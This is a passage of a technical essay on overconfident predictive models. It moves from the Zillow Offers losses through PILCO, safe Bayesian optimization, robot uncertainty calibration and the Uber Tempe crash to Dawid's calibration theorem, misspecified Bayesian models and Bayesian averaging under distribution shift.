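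In a live search, the surrogate trained with the Brier score ranked the candidates, and the GPU timed the top quarter. Compared with a search that used the same number of GPU measurements but no surrogate, this search found a faster kernel on three tasks, one of about the same speed on a fourth, and kernels 5% and 7% slower on the other two. On those last two tasks, both searches had found nearly their best kernels within the first few steps. Timing every kernel the surrogate picks limits the optimizer's curse. If the surrogate overestimates a kernel, the search wastes only that kernel's measurement, which gives its actual speed.

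### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them a few months later. The business relied on forecasts of each home's resale price. In November 2021, after three and a half years, Zillow announced that it would close the business.

Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to take possession of, but later reported that its inventory losses that quarter were lower than expected. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032.

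Zillow Group itself blamed forecast error. On its earnings call, the chief executive, Rich Barton, said the plan had been to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home. Instead, the company gained 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. He said the forecasts had missed in both directions "by much more than we modeled as possible", which means the company had been overconfident about them. Barton also blamed shortages of labour and supplies, which left homes unsold for longer and exposed them to further price changes.

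The swing of more than ten percentage points between quarters must have come mostly from something the homes had in common. If the errors for different homes had been independent, with a standard deviation of 10%, the average over 3,000 homes would have varied by only about 0.2%. The housing market is the obvious candidate. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures for homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, which seem to have been Zillow's main market. In May 2021, sales of these homes were 48% higher than a year earlier, but by the autumn that growth had fallen to about 3%. As with the five reward models, accuracy on individual homes is a poor guide to an error that affects them all at once. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives a median error of 2.65% for its public estimates of the value of homes listed for sale, but those are estimates of current values, and the business depended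 on prices three to six months ahead.

A second explanation is that sellers were more likely to accept an offer when Zillow had overvalued their homes. Darden's *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a business-school teaching case, presents this as one possible reason for the failure. An owner who knows of a damp basement will accept an offer that doesn't account for it, while an owner whose home is better than the data indicate will sell elsewhere. Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow, so this selection effect could have been large.

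This problem needs a different remedy from the optimizer's curse. Ranking by posterior mean protects a buyer from the bias its own choices would introduce, because those choices depend only on what it already knows, but a seller's acceptance is new information. Suppose a buyer has a perfectly calibrated forecast for a home, with a mean of $300,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, and offers $300,000. If the owner knows the true value and accepts only when the offer is higher, the homes the buyer gets are worth $284,000 on average. Lowering the offer to $290,000 would not solve the problem, because the average value of those homes would fall to about $277,000. The buyer needs a forecast of the home's value given that the owner accepts. It also needs enough sellers who will take less than their home is worth in exchange for a quick sale.

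The public figures do not show how much of Zillow's loss came from selection by sellers. Steady selection would have reduced profits in every quarter, so it cannot by itself explain a gain of nearly 6% followed by a loss of similar size. The selection could have worsened as the market slowed, if owners noticed the change before the forecasts reflected it. One could test this by comparing the forecast errors for homes that Zillow bought with those for similar homes whose owners declined an offer and sold to someone else in the same months. A market-wide error would affect both groups equally, while selection by sellers would make the overestimates larger among the homes Zillow bought.

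## How controllers fail when a learned model hides its uncertainty

A controller repeatedly chooses an action, such as a motor force, to steer a machine toward a goal. If nobody has an accurate description of how the machine moves, engineers can fit a dynamics model that predicts the machine's next state, such as its positions and speeds, from its current state and the action. To plan many steps ahead, the controller uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. Small errors can grow with each step, and a model that outputs only one predicted state does not show when this is happening.

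### How one-step errors compound

Take a system with one number x as its state, whose next state is ax plus the action. A model that gets this right except for an extra error e at each step will, after T steps, be wrong by

e(1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1))

If a model adds 1 mm of error at each step of a 25-step plan, the total error depends heavily on a, the factor by which each step multiplies the error already accumulated. If a is 0.8, so that disturbances die out, the total stays below 5 mm. If a is 1, it reaches 25 mm. If a is 1.2, so that disturbances grow, as they do for a pole balanced on its end, it reaches 472 mm. A test of one-step predictions would show an error of 1 mm in all three cases.

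In real systems, predicted states can also drift into regions where the model has no data and its one-step error is much larger. A single fitted function indicates no more uncertainty there than elsewhere, so nothing in the plan shows that it has left the data. The optimizer's curse makes such plans more likely, because the planner searches for the lowest predicted cost.

*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (McAllister and Rasmussen, 2016) uses the term "model bias" for the mistake of planning with a plug-in prediction. The risk is especially high for a robot that must learn from a few trials, because so little data leaves many models plausible.

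### PILCO

PILCO, short for Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control, averages over the plausible dynamics instead of choosing one version. Its standard test is the cart-pole swing-up, in which a cart on a track has to swing a hanging pendulum upright and then balance it. Deisenroth and colleagues describe the method as a loop:

1. Apply random forces to the machine and record what happens.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the data so far. The inputs are the state and the action, and the output is the change in state.
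3. Predict the distribution of the state at every future step under the current controller.
4. Calculate the expected total cost from those distributions, and adjust the controller's parameters to reduce it. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cost stops falling.
5. Run the new controller on the machine, add the new data, and go back to step 2.

Step 3 is difficult because, after the first time step, the input to the Gaussian process is itself uncertain. PILCO averages over both the possible states and the possible dynamics. The variance of the predicted change is the Gaussian process's variance, averaged over the possible states, plus the variance of its mean forecast across those states. The first part grows when a plan reaches states unlike the training data, and the second carries forward the uncertainty from earlier time steps. PILCO approximates the resulting distribution, which is usually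 not normal, with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, which is called moment matching.

The cost at distance d from the target is

c = 1 − exp(−d²/2σ_c²)

which is 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away. With this cost, uncertainty can be good or bad. Let σ_c be 0.25 m, in one dimension. If the predicted position is centred 1 m from the target, the expected cost is 0.999 when its standard deviation is 0.1 m and 0.91 when it is 0.5 m, so the controller prefers the uncertain option. If the prediction is centred on the target, the expected costs are 0.07 and 0.55, and the controller prefers the certain one. PILCO therefore explores when it expects to miss the target and becomes careful when it expects to reach it.

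A controller that prefers uncertain states would be dangerous if some of those states were collisions, but designers can penalize collisions in its objective. Deisenroth and colleagues report that when they did so, the robot never hit an obstacle, even during training. It kept well away from obstacles at first, while the model's predictions were still uncertain.

### The same controller without model uncertainty

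Deisenroth and colleagues tested whether the averaging mattered by running the simulated swing-up with two dynamics models. One was the full Gaussian process, and the other used only its mean forecast and ignored the model's uncertainty. Controllers trained with the full model succeeded 94.52% of the time, while those trained with the mean forecast alone never succeeded.

Random forces rarely bring the pendulum near the upright position, so both versions had to extrapolate. The deterministic model's long-range predictions ended far from the target, where the cost is almost flat. Small changes to the controller therefore hardly changed the predicted cost, and the method could not identify which were improvements.

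This is strong evidence that PILCO needs the model's uncertainty, but the deterministic model's score of zero also reflects PILCO's cost function. A wide predictive distribution extends into the region where the cost slopes, which gives the method a direction to follow. A deterministic model might do better with a different cost or with early data from near the target. The controller in this experiment also failed to learn the task, which is less dangerous than crashing while following a plan based on overconfident predictions.

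Understating the uncertainty also did some harm. Replacing the Gaussian process's mean forecast with a straight-line approximation in step 3 cut the computing time to between a tenth and a fifth, but often made the predicted variance too small. The success rate fell from about 95% on both tasks to 83% on the cart-pole and 80% on a double pendulum.

PILCO, using moment matching, learned to control a real cart-pole from 17.5 seconds of experience. On a simulated cart-pole, it needed less than a tenth of the data that earlier methods used.

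PILCO can still be overconfident because it treats the model's error as fresh noise at every step, but a model that is wrong about friction is wrong in the same direction each time. If an unknown error has a standard deviation of 1 mm and is the same at all 25 steps, the final position has a standard deviation of 25 mm. Treating the errors as independent gives only 5 mm. The same problem arose with the components that shared one unknown failure rate. Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but say that moment matching is usually conservative.

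Controllers can also fail when sensors are noisy. Balancing a pendulum requires strong reactions to small changes in its angle, so the controller also reacts strongly to errors in the measured angle. McAllister and Rasmussen note that the original PILCO fails under moderate sensor noise. Their version combines each reading with the model's prediction to estimate the state more accurately. It also simulates this filtering when it predicts the results of a controller, so it optimizes the controller to act on filtered estimates.

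### Probabilistic ensembles

Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a deep ensemble in which each network outputs a distribution for the next state.

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains how the PETS method plans. PETS samples many sequences of actions. For each sequence, it draws a set of possible next states, called particles, from the model's forecast. It feeds each particle back into the model to draw the following state, and repeats this to the end of the plan. It scores the sequence by the rewards along these simulated paths. If each particle stays with one of the model's networks, that network's repeated errors add up along the path, as they would in reality. If particles switch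 networks at every step, the errors partly cancel and the particles' spread can be too small, as in PILCO.

On several benchmarks, PETS matched the final performance of leading methods that learn without a dynamics model. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it needed 1/8 as many samples as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as many as Proximal Policy Optimization, two of those methods. These results measure speed of learning, not safety. A plan that crashes in one particle out of twenty can still have the highest average reward, so a designer who wants to limit the chance of a crash has to set that limit separately.

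### Safe Bayesian optimization

Some engineers need such a limit while they are still tuning a controller. To tune a drone's flight controller, for example, they have to fly the drone with each setting they test, and a bad one could crash it. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) addressed this problem with SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues had introduced the same year.

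Let f(x) be the performance of setting x, and call a setting safe if f(x) is at least h. SafeOpt starts with one or more settings that engineers already know to be safe. After each trial, it updates a Gaussian process, which gives every setting a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The lower confidence bound is

μ(x) − βσ(x)

where β sets the degree of caution. The simplest rule is to try only settings whose lower bound is above h. The original algorithm also uses a known limit L on how fast performance can change from one setting to another. A new setting counts as safe if a known safe one has a lower bound that stays above h after subtracting L times the distance between them. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might reveal further safe ones, SafeOpt tries the one with the most uncertain performance.

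For example, suppose h is 0, L is 2 per unit of distance, and a safe setting has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. With β = 2, its lower bound is 3, so the algorithm may try anything within 1.5 units of that setting. With β = 4, the lower bound is 1, and the distance shrinks to 0.5 units.

### How the guarantee gets lost

SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with a chosen high probability, it never tries an unsafe setting. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that the proof requires β, which scales the width of the confidence bounds, to be set so that the bounds hold at every setting and after every trial. Every implementation they knew of used a convenient constant instead, such as 2, 3 or 4. For a single setting, β = 2 gives a lower bound that holds about 98% of the time, averaged over functions drawn from the prior. But the engineer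 has one fixed function, and the algorithm relies on its bounds at many settings and after many trials.

When the noise variance λ in the Gaussian process is at most 1, a valid choice is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

δ is the accepted probability of failure, R limits the size of the noise, and K is the kernel matrix of the settings tried so far. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and wiggly the function is relative to the kernel.

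Fiedler and colleagues generated a function with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times for each of three choices of β. Two of those choices used the formula with δ = 0.01.

| Choice of β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Constant, 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm, 10 | 0 |
| Formula with the norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |

The formula explains the first result, since with a norm of 10 the bounds are valid only if β is greater than 10, more than five times the usual constant. The model had the right kernel and length-scale, which engineers would rarely know in practice. However, these figures come from one simulated function. In a separate test of β = 2 on 100 functions, the bounds failed somewhere in 27% of datasets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. This much variation implies that the bounds failed nearly every time for some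 functions and hardly ever for others.

Engineers cannot find a good β by trial and error, because the errors would be the crashes they want to avoid. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently derive B, the limit on the norm, from ordinary engineering knowledge. If engineers guess a very high B, the lower bounds become so low that no new setting qualifies as safe, and the search gets stuck.

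### Separating safety from the learned model

The repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose, called LoSBO, keeps the Gaussian process but does not use it to decide what is safe. It assumes that measurement noise never exceeds E and that performance never changes faster than L. After a trial at x gives a reading y, a setting x′ counts as safe if

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

The proof takes two steps. True performance at x is at least y − E, because the noise is at most E. Performance at x′ can be lower than that by at most L times the distance between them, so it is at least h. If both assumptions hold, every trial is safe with certainty. In the earlier example, a reading of 5 with noise of at most 0.5 would allow trials within 2.25 units. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor choice of β can slow the search but cannot make a trial unsafe.

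This safety depends on the assumption about E, which can fail because normally distributed noise has no upper limit. Repeating a measurement would narrow a confidence interval, but it does not reduce E. LoSBO performed well in simulations, but Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it will explore all the settings it could safely reach.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L and E are also unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Its own algorithm estimates an upper limit on the norm from data, with a proof of safety. Fiedler and colleagues partly answer the objection by noting that L can come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. This seems right for many machines, since an engineer can often say how sharply performance could change but would struggle to put a number on the norm. Estimating either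 quantity from trials is harder to justify, because the trials themselves have to be safe, and performance may drop suddenly just outside the conditions they cover.

### Calibrating a robot's predictions of its own motion

Another approach is to keep the learned model and use recorded outcomes to correct its uncertainty. Marques and Berenson (2026) test this in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* on a simulated robot that crosses slippery ground. The robot's dynamics model is accurate on normal ground, but on slippery patches the robot's speed carries it 1.3 times as far as the model predicts, and its actions have 1.3 times the predicted effect.

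The OCULAR method divides recorded movements into groups with similar prediction errors, based on the robot's speed, its action and the camera's view ahead. In each group, conformal prediction determines how much to enlarge the model's 90% region for the next state. The recordings come from other maps, so the robot doesn't have to explore a new icy area to find out that it is slippery. The table compares OCULAR with the uncalibrated model and with a method that uses a single enlargement factor everywhere. Each method had 30 runs on each of four maps, and a run succeeded if the robot reached all its goals without a collision.

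| Method | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground | Successful runs, by map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 90% | 6% | 0–33% |
| One factor everywhere | 100% | 62–72% | 0% |
| OCULAR | 91% | 91–94% | 100% |

The uncalibrated robot picked up too much speed on slippery ground and crashed. The robot with one calibration factor failed because it overestimated its uncertainty on normal ground, where its regions were 40 to 53 times as large as they needed to be. Every plan it considered appeared to end in a collision, so the planner could not tell safe plans from unsafe ones and headed for the goal.

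A version of OCULAR without the camera also succeeded in every run, though it took 2% to 7% more steps, so the safety in this test came mainly from letting the enlargement depend on speed and action. The guarantee covers only the next step, and an average run took about 180 to 280 steps, so a 10% chance of a miss at each step is little help in judging the safety of a whole trip. Thirty successes in a row are also compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The method assumes that the recordings include similar ice and that the robot identifies obstacles perfectly.

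### Predicting the chance of staying safe

Mao and colleagues tested the camera-based safety predictions described earlier on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart-pole and a small physical car. Predicting further ahead made the raw probabilities much worse. For a network that went straight from images to a safety probability, the expected calibration error on the cart-pole rose from 0.13 at 10 steps to 0.74 at 30. Recalibration brought both below 0.01. On the physical car, it reduced the error from 0.07 to 0.03 at 30 steps and from 0.28 to 0.07 at 90. Some of the original error may have come from training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, although the two were not equally common in practice.

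The same network also got worse at distinguishing safe situations from unsafe ones as it predicted further ahead, and recalibration does little to correct such errors. As a yes/no classifier for the physical car, it labeled 26% of unsafe situations as safe at 30 steps and 43% at 90.

Mao and colleagues also used conformal prediction to bound the calibration error. The measured errors fell within these bounds 96% to 98.5% of the time, but the bounds apply to the average over a group of similar forecasts, not to a single forecast. For the physical car, the average bound was 0.06, so a group of forecasts of 99% safety could have a true average of 93%. That is too imprecise for a system that needs to keep the risk below 1%. The method also needs many labelled failures. For the physical car, people spent five to ten hours labelling more than 10,000 images.

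Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, build calibration into the training of a model that predicts collisions. In simulation, an added penalty for miscalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.04 and barely changed how well the model ranked actions by risk. The model ranks the proposed movements, and fixed checks on geometry and mechanical limits rule out unacceptable ones, so, as in LoSBO, the learned model does not decide what is safe. Across 600 simulated episodes, the combination succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the checks alone. It also succeeded 3 points more often than ranking alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Zhong and colleagues work for a robotics company and have not yet tested the full system on a real robot.

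### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the software's behaviour in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. Over the next few seconds, the software changed its classification of her several times among "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Its prediction of her path depended on the class. It treated an object in the "other" class as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path,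 so its predictions did not account for her steady movement across the road. It did not identify an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

The repeated changes of class were a sign of uncertainty, but the path prediction didn't use it. A forecast that averaged over the possible classes and kept the earlier positions would probably have shown, seconds earlier, a substantial chance of the pedestrian entering the car's lane. Averaging over classes might not have been enough, because the designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

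Other causes were unrelated to prediction. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before braking after it detected an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking system while the computer was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

The Board concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly and failing to guard against their growing complacency. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

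## When the posterior predictive distribution is itself overconfident

A posterior predictive distribution, like the path predictions in Uber's software, cannot allow for a possibility its designers left out. It averages only over the parameter values in the model, with weights that start from the prior. If none of those values describes what happens, the forecast can be as overconfident as a plug-in prediction.

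### Calibration under one's own prior

Suppose a factory makes components whose failure rates really are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forecast of 1/22 after 20 trials without a failure is then calibrated across those components. For any model and prior, if the parameter comes from the prior and the data from the model, events with a forecast probability of p happen in a share p of cases. Each forecast p is the probability of the event given the data, so averaging over all the datasets that lead to the same p gives p again.

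This calibration holds on average over the prior, so it can disappear when the prior is wrong. Suppose an engineer expects failure rates of about 1% and uses a beta prior with a = 1 and b = 99. After 20 trials without a failure, the forecast probability that the next trial fails is 1/120, or about 0.8%. If the factory's failure rates are actually spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the next trial after such a run fails about 4.5% of the time, more than five times as often as forecast.

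The rules of probability can extend calibration from some forecasts to others, but only if the initial forecasts are calibrated. For example, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) shows that if the forecasts for two mutually exclusive events are calibrated, a forecast that one or the other will happen is calibrated only if it equals the sum of those two forecasts.

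### Dawid's theorem

Philip Dawid proved a stronger result in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), for forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. The forecaster starts with a joint distribution over everything that might happen and uses it each day to state the probability of rain tomorrow, given everything seen so far. Test days are then selected by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as "days with a forecast near 30%" or "days after rain". If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero.

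The proof uses the forecast errors, meaning the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. According to the forecaster, each error has a mean of zero given the past. The proof divides the first error on a test day by 1, the second by 2, and so on. The jth scaled error then has a variance of at most 1/(4j²), and these variances have a finite sum. The running total of the scaled errors therefore converges, which is possible only if the average of the unscaled errors goes to zero.

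The result is awkward because real forecasters are often miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature. The forecaster must then believe that each temperature has an independent 50% chance of exceeding its median. If 80 of the first 100 temperatures do so, the forecaster had given that outcome a probability of less than one in a billion. Dawid points out that the obvious response, raising future medians, is incoherent because each median was already supposed to take the whole record into account. He accepted the incoherence. A forecaster should treat a personal distribution as tentatively as a statistical system and replace it when it fails, although nothing guarantees that the replacement will do better.

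In a published comment, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence requires only that beliefs be consistent with one another, not that they describe the world well. He added that nobody could really write down the joint distribution, because it would have to anticipate every future discovery about the weather.

The theorem also depends on feedback, as Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explain in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. A forecaster who predicts 50 further trials of one component all at once has no reason to expect close calibration, because the trials share one unknown failure rate.

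Oakes (1985) answered a question Dawid had raised by proving that no coherent distribution can use its own record to stay calibrated whatever happens. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast probability of rain is below 50%. The forecasts are then miscalibrated, because it always rains after a low forecast and never after a high one. Forecasters who randomize can avoid this problem in some versions of the setup, where the weather cannot depend on the number they finally announce.

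Dawid later viewed calibration as a check on a forecaster. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), he notes that failing a calibration test discredits the whole distribution, because the forecaster was certain of passing. Passing is informative if the tests are demanding enough. Two forecasters who use the same information and pass every test that can be built from it must eventually give nearly the same probabilities. This result concerns infinite sequences, so it does not determine the right probability for any one case.

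### Belot's objection

The philosopher Gordon Belot thinks that a Bayesian's certainty of being calibrated in the long run counts against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) describes a game in which two players build an infinite record of snowy and snowless days by taking turns to add a finite block, while a Bayesian forecasts the chance of snow each day. On each turn, the second player adds a snowy day whenever the forecast is below 50% and a snowless day otherwise, and stops once the average error on either the low or the high forecasts exceeds 0.25. This happens infinitely often whatever the first player does, so the forecaster is never calibrated. Topologists call a set of sequences meagre, or negligibly small, if the second player can always keep the record out of it. The sequences on which a given Bayesian is calibrated form a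 meagre set, yet the Bayesian gives that set a probability of 1.

Belot (2013) makes a similar argument in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride) about learning whether a sequence, revealed one digit at a time, is periodic. A Bayesian who never makes up their mind for good on a finite amount of data will, for typical sequences, switch between "probably periodic" and "probably not" forever. Any open-minded method has this difficulty, but Belot objects that Bayesians must also be certain that it will not happen to them, so they are forbidden "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

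Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, questions this sense of "typical" by noting that the set of sequences in which heads has a long-run frequency of one half is also meagre. By this standard, a fair coin typically violates the law of large numbers, which is a good reason not to expect topologically typical sequences. Belot's defenders can answer that probability is no more neutral a standard here, because the probabilities are the forecaster's own.

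Zaffora Blando lists other replies that change the theory by using sets of probabilities instead of single ones, ignoring distinctions that only infinitely many observations could reveal, or dropping countable additivity. The convergence theorems rely on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart argue that some critics have answered a version of the objection with stronger conditions than Belot's own. Zaffora Blando keeps the standard theory and examines where the problem arises. Bayesian success is also typical in the topological sense for several classes of questions whose answers depend almost continuously on the data, but every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not typical in that sense.

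Belot sees no special problem for a practical statistician, who never deals with infinite sequences. But a Bayesian system's confidence in its own calibration follows from its assumptions, so that confidence is not evidence that the system is calibrated.

### The least bad parameter value

A posterior can become very narrow without being near the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) describes extreme cases in which an agent approaches certainty in a false hypothesis and cannot distinguish this from approaching certainty in a true one. A misspecified model can have a similar effect in ordinary statistics.

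Suppose engineers test a vessel at loads between 0 and 1. At load x, the true mean pressure is 100 + 10x², and readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The engineers fit a straight line with wide priors, then forecast the pressure at a load of 2. The true mean there is 140, so the pressure will almost certainly exceed the vessel's limit of 130.

No straight line matches the true process, so with enough data the posterior narrows around the line with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, which is 98.3 + 10x. At a load of 2, this line gives a pressure of 118.3. After ten readings, the predictive probability that the pressure exceeds 130 is already about 1 in 10,000. After a hundred, the slope has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.3 and the probability is below one in a trillion, but the forecast is no more accurate.

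A coverage check across the tested loads would not reveal this. The model treats the misfit as noise and estimates a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 0.5, so its 95% intervals contain about 96% of new readings at those loads. Only checking each load separately would show a problem, because coverage drops to about 57% at a load of exactly 1.

### Grünwald and van Ommen's example

In the straight-line example, the posterior finds the best line available. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show that a posterior may fail to find the best line. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, x was uniform between −1 and 1, and y was pure noise around zero. On tails, x and y were both exactly zero. The true mean of y is therefore zero for every x, and a flat line at zero describes it perfectly.

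They then fitted polynomials of up to degree 50, averaging over the degrees with standard priors. The only false assumption was that the noise is the same at every x. With 100 points, the averaged curve had spurious wiggles and predicted badly. In their main experiments, which used many independent input variables instead of powers of x, the posterior moved toward more and more complex models as data accumulated. The same method did very well on the noisy points alone, even though the points they removed lay exactly on the true line.

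This happens because an average of several models can behave unlike any of them. Each polynomial has constant noise, but averaging polynomials that agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere gives a forecast that is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, as the data are. This average can have a better logarithmic score than the best single model, so the posterior need not concentrate on the flat line. Grünwald and van Ommen note that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about the logarithmic score. It does worse at predicting the mean of y and at estimating its own squared error.

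Their remedy is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power η, called the learning rate:

p_η(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ)^η p(θ)

Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, η = 0 gives the prior, and values in between reduce the weight of the data. For the component with no failures in 20 trials, η = 0.4 has the same effect as reducing the 20 trials to 8, so with a uniform prior the predicted chance of failure rises from 1/22 to 1/10.

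The usual Bayesian method of choosing η does not work here because it scores the averaged forecast and picks values near 1. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm tries several values of η, going through the data in order for each. At each new point, it averages the logarithmic penalties of the individual parameter values over the tempered posterior. This average is high when the posterior is spread over models that disagree, even if their combined forecast is good. It then picks the η with the lowest total. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose about 0.4 and recovered a nearly flat line. Across the experiments, it predicted much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right.

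These simulations used an unusual kind of noise, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether real data cause the same problem needs further study. Tempering also cannot add a model that was left out. With η = 0.4 and a hundred readings, the straight-line forecast for a load of 2 would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 instead of 1.0, and the limit of 130 would still be ten standard deviations away.

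### Bayesian averaging under distribution shift

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that Bayesian neural networks with unusually accurate posteriors could do worse under distribution shift than a single fitted network. Many researchers had expected Bayesian neural networks to handle shift well, because different plausible networks should disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

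They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using all the training data at every step, and averaged the predictions of 90 sampled networks. They compared this average with a single network trained toward the weights of highest posterior density and with an ensemble of ten such networks. The training data were MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The tests included related images from other collections and versions of both datasets corrupted with noise, blur or fog.

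The most striking figures come from a larger network that Izmailov had tested in an earlier study. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was about 5 percentage points more accurate than the single network. On the most heavily pixelated images, it was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%, although people could still easily recognize the pictures. The smaller networks showed a similar pattern:

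- On foggy or brightened digits, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while the ensemble was over 90% accurate.
- On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were nearly 20 points less accurate than the single network.
- On photographs from another collection, the Bayesian average beat the single network but not the ensemble.

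The cause is easiest to see in the corners of the MNIST images, which are always black. A black pixel has a value of zero, so the weights attached to it have no effect on any training prediction. The data provide no information about these weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random values for them. This does no harm until a corrupted image has bright corners. If 100 of these pixels take the value 1, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the input of each first-layer unit, since the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging over networks does not cancel the effect, because the units respond non-linearly.

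The single network avoids the problem as a side effect of its training, which penalizes large weights. The corner weights do nothing to improve the fit, so the penalty drives them to zero and the network ignores those pixels. Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data. They tested this by adding noise to MNIST images. When the noise was in the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, it hurt the Bayesian average but not the single network. Noise in the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

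Here the posterior stays too wide in directions the data do not constrain, which is nearly the opposite of the straight-line failure, where it became too narrow around a bad value. Very small datasets leave more directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian average was 53.4% accurate and the single network 66.4%, but with 1,000 digits both were about 90% accurate.

The damage was mainly to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average was still, on average, better calibrated than the single network, but it was much worse calibrated than the ensemble under strong corruption. For pixelation and one type of noise, it was also worse calibrated than the single network. Although the ensemble was a cruder approximation to the posterior, it predicted better here because it averages networks that all ignore the constant directions.

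Neither priors with heavier tails nor "cold" posteriors, which are sharpened, solved the problem, but a prior matched to the inputs helped. This prior gives the first-layer weights a covariance of αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and ε is a small constant. The weights therefore stay close to zero in directions where the inputs never vary. With this prior, Bayesian networks improved on most of the shifts and became competitive with ensembles. It was not enough for the convolutional network on MNIST, where a second prior that constrains the sum of the weights gave a substantial further improvement.

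The new prior did not help with another kind of shift. In one test, ten pixels revealed the correct digit during training but not afterwards. The fully connected network was 90.8% accurate with the ordinary prior and 87.0% accurate with the new one. The new prior allows large weights on inputs that vary a lot, and these included the misleading pixels. The experiments used mostly small networks because sampling took hours on eight processors.

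*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), by Florian Seligmann and colleagues, later compared methods that need less computation, using larger networks and more realistic distribution shifts. Ensembles of several approximate posteriors generally improved accuracy and calibration, but they had no such advantage in fine-tuning large language models.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, shows how far predictions can deteriorate in practice. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) independently tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine.

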